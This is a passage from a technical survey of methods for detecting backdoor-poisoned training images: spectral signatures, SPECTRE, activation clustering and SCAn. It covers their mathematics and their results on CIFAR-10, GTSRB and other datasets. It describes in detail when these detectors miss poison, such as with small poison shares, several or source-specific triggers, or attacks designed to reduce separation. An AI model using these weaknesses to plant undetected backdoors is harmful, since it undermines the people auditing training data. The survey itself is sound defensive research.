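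Tran and colleagues do not check these figures against their condition, but we can if we assume 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images, as in the attack they plot. Adding the poison moves the class mean by $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|$. For the birds this shift was 6.194, so $\|\Delta\|$ was about 68 and $\|\Delta\|^2$ about 4,640. The variance along a singular vector is the squared singular value divided by the number of vectors, so the largest variance among the clean birds was $1{,}194^2/5{,}000$, or about 285. If $\sigma^2$ is 285, the condition requires $\|\Delta\|^2$ to be at least 18,800, about four times the estimated 4,640.

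In all five runs with 500 poisoned images labelled "bird", the method still left at most seven of them in the data. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, partly because Chebyshev's inequality allows for distributions with much heavier tails than most real ones.

The other reason is that $\sigma^2$ is the variance in the widest direction, while the overlap between the groups depends on their spread along $v$. With the poison included, the variance along $v$ was $1{,}613^2/5{,}500$, or about 473. The gap between the means can account for about 384 of this, which is its square multiplied by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.083. That leaves a variance of about 90 within the groups, or a standard deviation of 9.5. On this estimate, the two means were about seven standard deviations apart along $v$, the direction the method used.

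A more realistic test is whether the variance from the gap exceeds the largest variance in the clean data. It did for the birds, at 384 against 285, and by a wider margin for the cats, at about 539 against 207.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested 18 backdoors on a ResNet. They chose four pairs of source and target classes by hand and four at random. The triggers were single pixels, X shapes and L shapes in various positions and colours. They tested each backdoor with 250 and with 500 poisoned images and ran the removal step once.

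| | 250 poisoned images | 500 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success before removal | 74.2–99.8% | 89.8–99.9% |
| Poisoned images left, all 18 runs | 116 of 4,500 | 19 of 9,000 |
| Most left in one run | 57 | 7 |
| Runs with none left | 9 | 11 |
| Attack success after retraining | 0–8.3% | 0–8.2% |

No retrained network had an attack success rate more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network, so the rates of around 8% after retraining are not a sign that the backdoor survived. The retrained networks had between 92.2% and 93.0% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data, so removing some clean images from every class did no measurable harm.

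The method does not have to find every poisoned image if too few remain for the network to learn the trigger. In the worst run, 57 poisoned images remained, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74% to 2%. With 250 poisoned images at the start, five runs left more than one poisoned image behind, and in all five the original backdoor had worked less than 90% of the time.

Results were similar on VGG, an older type of image network. Tran and colleagues used 500 poisoned images there because 250 often failed to plant the backdoor. Across all runs, the method missed 47 of 9,000 poisoned images, 23 of them in the worst run.

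### When the clean data vary more than the poison

The method's main weakness is that it always follows the largest variation, whatever causes it. Take a simple case in which the widest clean direction is at right angles to the gap. Let $\lambda$ be the variance along that clean direction and $s^2$ the spread within the groups along the gap. Then $v$ points along the gap only if

$$s^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 > \lambda .$$

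Otherwise $v$ points along the clean direction, and the scores measure something like how much snow is in the picture. The poisoned samples may be far from the clean ones, but the scores don't measure distance in the direction that separates them.

In the bird example, $s^2$ is 90, $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 4,640 and $\lambda$ is 285, so the switch would occur at a poison share of about 4.4%, or 230 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones. This rough estimate assumes that the gap stays the same size when there is less poison, which may not be true, but it shows why the method can work perfectly with 500 poisoned images and fail with 100 or 200.

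Tran and colleagues tested this risk by merging cats and dogs into one class called "pets", which should vary more than either animal alone. They labelled poisoned cars as pets and, in other runs, poisoned pets as cars. The method removed every poisoned sample from the merged class in all eight runs, and after retraining no backdoor in either direction worked more than 0.3% of the time.

This result is encouraging, but the test may not have been hard. The network learned a single label for both animals, so separating them in its later layers would have done little to reduce the training loss. Tran and colleagues do not report how much merging the classes increased the variance in those layers.

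Hayase and colleagues found much less reliable results when they ran the 2018 method again. They used a single-pixel trigger, 500 poisoned images and ten pairs of classes:

| Poisoned images and their label | Poisoned images removed | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats labelled "ship" | 491 | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Ships labelled "frog" | 491 | 96.4% | 0.1% |
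| Trucks labelled "deer" | 471 | 94.2% | 0.4% |
| Horses labelled "plane" | 459 | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 423 | 99.0% | 35.7% |
| Birds labelled "dog" | 417 | 96.3% | 68.2% |
| Planes labelled "truck" | 397 | 97.8% | 65.5% |
| Deer labelled "car" | 283 | 95.1% | 99.4% |
| Frogs labelled "bird" | 262 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Cars labelled "horse" | 195 | 96.3% | 93.3% |

The backdoor was strong in all ten cases, so a weak backdoor cannot explain the failures. The method removed more than half the poisoned images in nine cases, but the backdoor survived in six of the ten because 77 or more remaining poisoned images were enough to keep it working.

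Hayase and colleagues attribute failures like these to the clean data. They found that the direction separating poisoned from clean samples often had much less variance than the top direction. When they plotted one attack along the top two directions, the poisoned and clean samples were mixed together. The groups were distinct along the two directions that best separated them, but both groups varied too little there for SVD to rank those directions first.

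The method also relies on all the poisoned samples lying in roughly the same direction. If a class contains samples with different triggers, each set can add variance in its own direction, and there may be no single direction that stands out. In a test with two pixel triggers and 500 poisoned images, Hayase and colleagues found that the 2018 method removed only 172 of them, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time after retraining.

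Removing samples along the wrong direction can increase the share of poisoned samples. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) describes a theoretical case in which all the poison lies at right angles to the top direction. After projection, the poisoned samples are near the centre and get low scores, so the filter removes only clean ones. With 500 poisoned samples in a class of 5,500, removing 750 clean samples would raise the poison share from 9.1% to 10.5%.

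A longer list of directions would not fully solve the problem, because a clean subgroup can add the same kind of term to the covariance matrix as poison does. If 9% of the deer in a dataset stand in snow, and the network represents them differently from the others, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defence faces this difficulty, because without assumptions about the data or the attack, a trigger is just another feature. As an example, they planted a backdoor in a classifier for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, with hats as the trigger and cats as the target class. The poisoned samples were plausible pictures of cats in hats, with correct labels.

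Some triggers arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 networks more likely to predict "deer".

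## Removing the clean data's own variation before scoring

Plain SVD finds the direction in which a class varies most, even when the clean samples alone account for that variation. A defender can avoid this by first rescaling the data so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. Any direction that still has unusually high variance probably reflects something other than the clean data's variation. This rescaling, known as whitening, is the core of SPECTRE, the 2021 method of Hayase and colleagues.

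### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the clean samples of a class have a variance of 100 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2. Poisoned samples make up 2% of the class and have the same spread, but their mean lies 5 units further along axis 2. This gap adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 = 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 25 = 0.49$ to the variance along axis 2.

| | Variance on axis 1 | Variance on axis 2 | SVD picks |
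|---|---|---|---|
| No whitening | 100 | 1.49 | axis 1 |
| Whitening by the clean covariance | 1 | 1.49 | axis 2 |
| Whitening by the covariance of all samples | 1 | 1 | neither |

Without whitening, SVD picks axis 1, where clean and poisoned samples have the same distribution, so the scores can't separate them. Whitening by the clean covariance divides axis 1 by 10, its clean standard deviation, and leaves axis 2 unchanged. Axis 2 then has the largest variance because of the extra 0.49 from the poison. But if the defender uses the covariance of all the samples, whitening also divides axis 2 by $\sqrt{1.49}$, which removes the extra variance that would have revealed the poison.

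In real representations, the wide directions do not line up with the coordinates. The defender therefore multiplies each centred vector by the inverse square root of the clean covariance matrix:

$$h_i = \Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}\,(r_i - \mu_{\text{clean}}).$$

This divides by the clean standard deviation along each of the matrix's own perpendicular directions.

It is difficult to find $\Sigma_{\text{clean}}$ without knowing which samples are clean. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) used separate clean data in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*. In one test, they hid about 500 images with altered pixels among 4,500 ordinary CIFAR-10 images and computed the whitening from about 5,000 fresh images. Hayase and colleagues assume that the defender has no clean samples, so they must estimate the clean covariance from the poisoned class itself.

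### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

SPECTRE takes its estimator from the 2017 work on robust statistics that also inspired the plain SVD method. The estimator assumes that the clean data are Gaussian, so they follow a bell curve in every direction. Gaussian data with a given covariance should contain only a certain number of extreme values, and a small, distant group of poisoned samples produces too many. This excess can reveal that poison has inflated the covariance matrix, which the matrix alone cannot show.

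The estimator works as follows:

1. Split the samples into two halves, pair them up, subtract one member of each pair from the other and divide by $\sqrt{2}$. The differences have a mean of zero and the same covariance as the samples, so the estimator does not need to know the mean yet.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the differences, whiten them with it and discard any that are extremely long.
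3. Among quadratic functions of the coordinates, such as the square of one coordinate, find the one whose variance most exceeds what Gaussian data would produce.
4. If the excess is small, return the covariance. Otherwise discard the differences for which that function is most extreme, and go back to step 2.
5. Whiten the original samples with the result, then estimate their mean with a similar filter.

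In the worked example, step 2 gives both axes a variance of 1, but axis 2 still has more extreme values. The fourth power of a coordinate averages 3 on axis 1, as expected for Gaussian data with a variance of 1. On axis 2 it averages about 5.4, because about 4% of the differences involve one poisoned sample and lie far out. Discarding these differences brings the estimated variance on axis 2 back towards 1.

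For $d$-dimensional Gaussian data with a poisoned fraction $\varepsilon$, theory guarantees that the estimator's error is on the order of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, given roughly $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion samples, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the representations to a much smaller dimension $k$. Even with $k = 20$, the formula gives 160,000 samples, ignoring constant factors. The theorem gives a reason to try the estimator but doesn't guarantee that it will work on this dataset.

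### The algorithm and its score

For a class that the defender suspects, SPECTRE does the following:

1. Project the centred representations onto their top $k$ singular vectors.
2. Estimate the clean mean and covariance with the robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the samples with these estimates, including any that the estimator discarded.
4. Give each sample a quantum entropy score.
5. Remove the samples with the highest scores, up to 1.5 times the guessed number of poisoned samples.

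After whitening, a defender could simply score each sample by its squared length, or by its squared projection onto the new top direction. The quantum entropy score is a compromise between the two:

$$\tau_i = \frac{h_i^\top Q\, h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\| - 1}\right).$$

Here $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the whole class after whitening, $\|\tilde\Sigma\|$ is its largest variance along any direction, and $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The identity matrix $I$ is the covariance that perfectly whitened clean data would have. The matrix exponential keeps the eigenvectors of $\tilde\Sigma$ and changes only the eigenvalues.

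The score is therefore a weighted average of a sample's squared coordinates along those directions. A direction with variance $\lambda_j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \exp\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j - 1}{\lambda_{\max} - 1}\right).$$

A direction with a variance of 1, which shows no sign of poison, gets a weight of 1. The direction with the largest variance gets a weight of $e^\alpha$. If $\alpha = 0$, all directions count equally and the score is the squared length divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ approaches infinity, only the direction with the largest variance counts.

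Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives the widest direction about 55 times the weight of an ordinary one. Suppose there are 100 dimensions and only one has a variance above 1. That direction gets 36% of the total weight, compared with 1% at $\alpha = 0$. A poisoned sample 5 standard deviations out along that direction then gets about 8.9 added to its score, rather than 0.25, while a typical clean sample scores about 1. If several directions have extra variance, they all get extra weight.

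The name comes from an entropy that measures how evenly a matrix spreads its weight over different directions. Dong and colleagues derived the score by looking for weights that capture as much variance as possible while keeping this entropy high, with $\alpha$ setting the balance. They suggested $\alpha = 4$ as a rule of thumb. Their practical formula divides $\tilde\Sigma$ by its largest variance without first subtracting $I$. If one direction has a variance of 1.5 and the others have 1, this formula with $\alpha = 4$ gives that direction only 3.8 times the weight of the others. The version in SPECTRE gives much more weight to a direction with slightly larger variance.

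Hayase and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on three attacks with pixel triggers. The figures are the numbers of poisoned images left after removal:

| Attack | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=8$ | $\alpha=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 poisoned | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
| Two pixels, 250 poisoned | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| Three pixels, 62 poisoned | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

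The two extreme settings fail for opposite reasons. With 500 poisoned images and one trigger, the poisoned samples varied widely along many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line joining the clean and poisoned means. Scoring by that direction alone missed 118 poisoned images, while squared length missed three. With 62 images and three triggers, the poison stood out along only one direction, and squared length diluted that signal by including many uninformative directions. A value of 4 was best or equal best in all three cases. The middle row probably understates performance slightly, since the paper's main results for the same attack leave 13 poisoned images rather than 30.

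### Choosing the number of dimensions and the target class

No single value of $k$ works for every attack. If $k$ is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison, especially when there are few poisoned samples. If $k$ is too large, the projection keeps minor directions along which the clean data have too many extreme values, and the robust estimate fails. For example, $k$ had to be at most 55 for one clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images, but at least 85 for an attack with two pixel triggers and 31 poisoned images.

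The defender cannot count the poisoned samples that each $k$ removes, so Hayase and colleagues choose the $k$ that gives the highest average quantum entropy score. For each candidate $k$, they run SPECTRE and set aside the samples it would remove. They compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining samples, use it to whiten the whole class, and average the scores of all the samples, including those set aside. If the samples set aside include the poison, the covariance is nearly clean and the poisoned samples score very highly against it. Otherwise the poison still inflates the covariance, which lowers the average.

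| Choice of $k$ | Poison removed, average over attacks | Poison removed, worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest average score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best possible, using knowledge of the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The defender can use the same average to identify the target class, by repeating the search for every label and picking the label and $k$ with the highest average score. Hayase and colleagues tried this on the attacks with a success rate above 33%, and it found the right class for all of them.

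The procedure always selects exactly one class, even when the dataset is clean, and it would miss most of the poison in an attack with several target classes. If it selects the wrong class, SPECTRE removes only clean samples and leaves all the poison in place.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Hayase and colleagues compared SPECTRE with plain SVD on trucks labelled "deer". They ran both methods on the same class, and both removed the same number of images.

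| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defence | Removed by plain SVD | Attack success after plain SVD | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

With about 60 to 250 poisoned images, the backdoor works and plain SVD does not remove it. SPECTRE removes it, and the retrained networks still had 92.5% to 93.5% clean accuracy.

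With 125 poisoned images, plain SVD seemed to raise the attack success rate from 62.7% to 83.4%. Hayase and colleagues attribute this to the clean images it discarded, but discarding 187 clean images raises the poison share only from 2.4% to 2.5%. They also trained one network for each setting, so some of the rise may be due to chance. After a version of activation clustering removed 11 of the 125 poisoned images, the rate still rose to 84.2%.

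The advantage was larger for a periodic trigger, a faint repeating pattern over the whole image. Plain SVD found 19 of 500 poisoned images and left the backdoor working 97.6% of the time. SPECTRE found 493 and reduced the rate to 0.4%. In three clean-label attacks with 125 poisoned images each, plain SVD found 1, 0 and 28, and SPECTRE found all 125 each time.

To see which steps matter, Hayase and colleagues left out the whitening, then put it back with the ordinary covariance in place of the robust one. These are the numbers of poisoned images that each version found:

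| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One periodic trigger | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| Three pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| Two periodic triggers | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| One clean-label attack | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |

Whitening with the ordinary covariance did better than the worked example suggests. It makes the variance equal in every direction, so SVD can't single one out, but the poisoned samples stay apart from the clean ones. In the example, they would still lie about four standard deviations out on axis 2. A score based on vector length can find such samples if the gap is large enough compared with the number of dimensions, which may be why ordinary whitening was enough for the clean-label attack. For most of the other attacks, ordinary whitening found only some of the poison,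 while whitening with the robust estimate found nearly all of it.

### Where SPECTRE fails

The abstract of the published paper states that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors whenever the benchmark attacks succeed. The paper's own appendix contains exceptions. Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks on ten pairs of classes. With one pixel, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned images, or 118 of 125, for every pair. With three pixels, the results were much less even:

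| Poisoned images and their label | Poisoned images | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled "horse" | 500 | 498 | 98.6% | 0.0% |
| Planes labelled "truck" | 500 | 374 | 99.5% | 57.6% |
| Deer labelled "car" | 125 | 0 | 53.6% | 34.6% |
| Dogs labelled "cat" | 125 | 1 | 53.3% | 66.8% |

Hayase and colleagues suspect that in the failed cases the network merged the clean and poisoned representations before the layer they used. If so, better whitening would not help, because whitening can only enlarge a difference that the representations still contain. Using representations from an earlier layer might help.

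An independent test in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) found a sharper contrast between datasets. The test covered three runs of each attack, with about as little poison as the attack needed. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found between 78% and 100% of the poison across 11 attacks. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, it found at least 98% for four attacks, 39% for a fifth and 0% for the other four: the image-warping attack WaNet, a source-specific attack and two attacks designed to reduce the separation between poisoned and clean representations.

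The paper's explanation is that the separation varies between datasets and that a defender who trains the network in the ordinary way cannot control it. Choosing the wrong target class could also be the cause, since it would produce a rate of exactly zero, and all three runs gave exactly zero for each of the four attacks. For the source-specific attack, plain SVD found 98.7% of the poison in the same data, though it also flagged 25% of the clean images, so the representations must have contained some trace of the poison. A defender could guard against choosing the wrong class by looking at several high-scoring classes rather than only the top one.

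SPECTRE also flagged 7.5% of the images in a clean version of CIFAR-10, so its list of suspected samples is not evidence that an attack took place.

### The assumptions about the data and the amount of poison

The robust estimator needs clean data that are close to Gaussian. Hayase and colleagues found that extra dimensions could ruin the estimate, so $k$ has to be limited, which is evidence that the clean data do not meet this requirement. Clean subgroups, such as deer in snow, also cause problems, as they do for plain SVD. The estimator may treat them as contamination, and whitening will then make them stand out along with any poison.

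SPECTRE also needs an upper limit on the poison share, which affects the robust estimate, the choice of $k$, the choice of target class and the number of samples removed. In their main experiments, Hayase and colleagues removed 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. They found that the exact number removed matters little, because removing up to twice as many samples as were poisoned caught few more than removing exactly that many. But this does not show how the robust estimator behaves when the limit is badly wrong.

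Distilled datasets fall far outside these assumptions. Dataset distillation condenses a large training set into a few synthetic images, often ten per class. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied SPECTRE to a target class with equal numbers of poisoned and clean distilled images. They tried two network designs and two distillation methods on each of four datasets. Detection accuracy ranged from 20% to 100%, and in eight of the 16 cases it was 50% or lower, no better than guessing. It reached 100% twice on SVHN but never exceeded 50% on STL10, a set of object photographs.

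These results are weak evidence of how SPECTRE performs on ordinary datasets. With half the samples poisoned, a robust estimator has no majority to treat as clean, and there are too few images to estimate a covariance matrix reliably in many dimensions. But given these results, someone who obtains a distilled dataset from an outside supplier should not rely on SPECTRE to check it.

### What theory guarantees for Gaussian data

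The original SPECTRE paper gives no proof of how much poison the method removes. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) gave one for a simplified version in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. Their proof covers both ordinary training and federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data.

It assumes that the clean and poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution. After whitening by the clean covariance, the poisoned group's variance in every direction must be at most some number $\xi$ below 1, so it has to be more compact than the clean group. The size of the gap after whitening is

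$$\rho = \|\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}\Delta\| ,$$

which is 5 in the worked example. For any whole number $m$, there are constants $c_m$ and $c'_m$ such that if

$$\rho \ge c_m\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi} ,$$

the share of poison left after filtering is at most $c'_m\,\varepsilon^m$. This holds with a probability of 90%, provided that $\varepsilon$ is small and the number of samples is at least of the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^3$. With $m = 3$ and a poison share of 5%, for instance, the remaining share would be at most 0.0125% multiplied by the constant.

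The proof begins with the covariance of the whole class after robust whitening. It is close to

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,I + \varepsilon\,\tilde\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\Delta\tilde\Delta^\top ,$$

where the tildes mark whitened quantities. The identity matrix has no preferred direction, so only the gap and the small poisoned term can turn the top direction $v$. The error in the robust estimate is at most of the order of $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$. A standard result, the Davis–Kahan theorem, limits how far such an error can rotate $v$. If $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the gap, then

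$$\sin^2\theta \le c\,\frac{(\log(1/\varepsilon) + \xi)^2}{\rho^4}$$

for some constant $c$. The gap's contribution and the error both shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so the poison share almost cancels out. The last step uses the thin tails of Gaussian data. Very few clean samples lie more than a few times $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations out along $v$, so a cut-off there keeps nearly all of them and removes nearly all the poison beyond it.

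This condition is much less demanding for small amounts of poison than the one Tran and colleagues proved for plain SVD. When the poison share falls from 5% to 0.1%, their condition requires the gap to grow sevenfold, while the new one requires it to grow by about half. The new condition also compares the gap only with the clean data's spread along the same direction, so a large spread in other directions no longer matters. Part of the improvement comes from assuming Gaussian data, whereas the older proof allows any distribution with a limited variance.

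Wang and colleagues also show that a result like this requires robust whitening. Without whitening, all the poison can still be orthogonal to the top direction, in which case plain SVD misses it. Whitening by the ordinary covariance gives all directions the same variance, so the top direction is effectively random and, in a high-dimensional space, almost certain to be nearly orthogonal to the gap.

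The proof does not cover SPECTRE exactly as people use it. It sets $\alpha$ to infinity instead of 4, leaves the constants unspecified and requires far more samples than the experiments had. Wang and colleagues compared 50 clients at a time in their tests, while $d^2/\varepsilon^3$ is about 300,000 for their 32 dimensions with 15% of the clients malicious.

The guarantee also allows a little poison to remain, which matters if training never stops. On EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, Wang and colleagues made 3% of the clients malicious and ran SPECTRE in each of 12,000 training rounds. Enough poison got through that the attack success rate eventually approached 100%.

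## Decomposing representations into class identity and variation within the class

Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering in 2018, the same year as spectral signatures. It divides each class into two groups and tests whether they are really distinct, whereas spectral signatures scores samples along one direction. Tang and colleagues later built a stronger test, which uses the other classes to estimate how much the clean samples of a class normally vary.

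### Activation clustering

The method needs no clean samples. For each class, the defender does the following:

1. Collect the activations of the last hidden layer for every sample.
2. Reduce each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the projections are statistically independent of one another.
3. Divide the samples into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm starts with two centres, assigns each sample to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its samples, and repeats until nothing changes.
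4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

Step 2 helps because distances between points are less informative in high dimensions. Chen and colleagues found that ICA worked better than principal components and that using 6, 10 or 14 components gave roughly equal results.

Step 4 is necessary because 2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. One way to judge them is the silhouette score. Let $a_i$ be the average distance from sample $i$ to the rest of its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's score is

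$$\frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)} .$$

An average near 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart, and an average near 0 means that they overlap. Chen and colleagues suggest a cut-off between 0.10 and 0.15 for the class average. The defender treats the smaller cluster as poison if the average is above the cut-off.

The clustering worked almost perfectly in their tests. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 10% of each class poisoned, it put 99.97% of samples in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on road signs filmed from a car, or on film reviews where 10% of the "negative" class were positive reviews with a fixed signature at the end.

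The method also worked on varied classes. When Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with three other digits, accuracy was still 99.9%. They argue that training requires the network to distinguish the poisoned samples' original class from the target class, but not to separate 7s from 8s once they share a label.

Deciding which classes contained poison was harder. Across ten classes, the silhouette score ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 with poison and from 0.07 to 0.11 without it. A cut-off of 0.10 would flag three clean classes and miss at least one poisoned class. Raising it to 0.12 would flag no clean classes but miss two poisoned ones.

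A slower test separated poisoned clusters from clean ones much better. The defender removes a cluster, retrains the network without it and classifies the removed samples. The score is the number of samples classified as their own label divided by the number classified as the most common other label. It was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones, so a cut-off of 1 works well, but each cluster tested requires another training run.

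MNIST is an easy dataset, and these triggers were conspicuous. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the two groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

### What source-specific triggers change

If a trigger works only on images from one source class, the network has to recognise the original object as well as the trigger. In one test on traffic signs by Tang and colleagues, the network gave the target label to 98% of triggered images from the source class, but to only 4.7% of those from other classes. With the simple backdoor described earlier, more than half of all triggered images got the target label.

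The representation of a poisoned sample then depends on both the object and the trigger. When Tang and colleagues plotted the target class along its first two principal components, the poisoned and clean samples were mixed together, whereas a simple backdoor had produced two distinct groups.

This makes activation clustering much less reliable. For each kind of backdoor, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks on the GTSRB traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10. They set the silhouette cut-off so that activation clustering caught 95% of the poisoned classes. It flagged no clean classes when the triggers were source-agnostic, but when they were source-specific it flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on GTSRB and 21.1% on CIFAR-10.

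But groups that overlap along two directions may still be distinct along others. In the GTSRB test of SPECTRE described above, plain SVD could detect a trace of source-specific poison.

### A shared model of variation

SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, is the method that Tang and colleagues designed for source-specific triggers. It treats the representation of a sample in class $t$ as a sum of two parts:

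$$r = \mu_t + e .$$

All samples in the class share the identity $\mu_t$, while the variation $e$ differs from sample to sample. SCAn assumes that $e$ follows the same Gaussian distribution in every class, with mean zero and covariance matrix $S_e$. In face recognition, the identity would be the person, and the variation would include lighting, pose and expression. Under this assumption, a smile changes one person's representation in much the same way as another's.

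A poisoned class has two identities, $\mu_1$ for the clean samples and $\mu_2$ for the poisoned ones, with the same kind of variation around each. SCAn therefore tests, in four steps, whether two identities fit the class better than one.

**Estimating the covariances.** The defender needs $S_e$ and also $S_\mu$, the covariance of the identities across classes. SCAn estimates both from clean samples by expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters that describe them. For a class with $m$ clean samples and an average representation $\bar r$, measured from the overall mean, the estimated identity works out as

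$$\hat\mu = S_\mu\left(S_\mu + \tfrac{1}{m}S_e\right)^{-1}\bar r .$$

This pulls the class average towards the overall mean, more strongly when there are few samples. Subtracting $\hat\mu$ from each sample gives its variation. SCAn then recomputes $S_\mu$ from the identities and $S_e$ from the variations, and repeats until both matrices converge.

**Splitting each class.** SCAn assigns the samples of a class to two groups at random and estimates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. It then projects all the samples onto

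$$v = S_e^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_2),$$

the direction that best separates the two means relative to the shared variation. It puts the boundary halfway between the projected means, reassigns the samples and repeats until the groups stop changing. This amounts to 2-means after whitening by $S_e$.

**Comparing one group with two.** A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under two models. With Gaussian variation, it reduces to a difference of squared distances:

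$$J_t = \sum_i \Big[(r_i-\mu_t)^\top S_e^{-1}(r_i-\mu_t) - (r_i-\mu_{c(i)})^\top S_e^{-1}(r_i-\mu_{c(i)})\Big],$$

where $c(i)$ is the group that contains sample $i$. The more the samples gain by having two means rather than one, the larger $J_t$ is.

**Comparing the classes.** Splitting any class brings its samples closer to their group means, so even clean classes have a positive $J_t$. SCAn therefore looks for a class whose value is extreme compared with the others:

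$$J_t^* = \frac{|J_t - \text{median}(J)|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(J)} .$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the classes' values from their median, so a few poisoned classes barely affect it. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation for Gaussian data. SCAn flags a class if $J_t^*$ exceeds 7.39.

### Why sharing the covariance helps

Suppose each class has 1,000 samples in two dimensions. In every clean class, the variance is 100 along axis 1 and 1 along axis 2. One class contains 900 clean samples and 100 poisoned ones, whose mean is 6 units further along axis 2 than that of the clean samples.

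Taken alone, this class has a variance of 100 along axis 1 and 4.24 along axis 2. Ordinary 2-means would split it in half by axis 1 values, leaving about 50 poisoned samples in each half. The class's own covariance doesn't indicate that 4.24 is unusual.

The other classes supply the reason, since all of them have a variance of 1 along axis 2. Once the defender measures distances relative to $S_e$, the large spread along axis 1 no longer dominates, and the best split runs across axis 2. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) derives the size of the statistic for a correct split of $n_1$ clean and $n_2$ poisoned samples:

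$$J = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_e^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Here that is $90 \times 36 = 3{,}240$. The best split of a clean class cuts one Gaussian cloud through the middle and gives about 640, so the poisoned class stands out.

The fraction in the formula equals $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ times the size of the class, so SCAn also becomes less sensitive as the poison share falls. With 10 poisoned samples out of 1,000, separating them from the clean samples would give a statistic of 356. SCAn would get a higher value by splitting the clean samples through the middle, so the statistic would be little higher than in a clean class.

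### Detection results and clean data

Tang and colleagues compared SCAn with activation clustering on the same source-specific backdoors. With a cut-off that caught 95% of the poisoned classes, SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean classes on GTSRB and none on CIFAR-10. They also tried four source-specific triggers on ImageNet and on MegaFace, a dataset of faces from 647,608 people. SCAn's statistic was orders of magnitude higher for the target class than for the clean classes.

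For the large comparison, SCAn had 1,000 clean images, or 2% to 3% of each training set. Since all the classes share one covariance matrix, each class needs only a few clean samples. In a separate check, clean data equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough. SCAn also tolerated poison among the supposedly clean images, up to 17% of each class.

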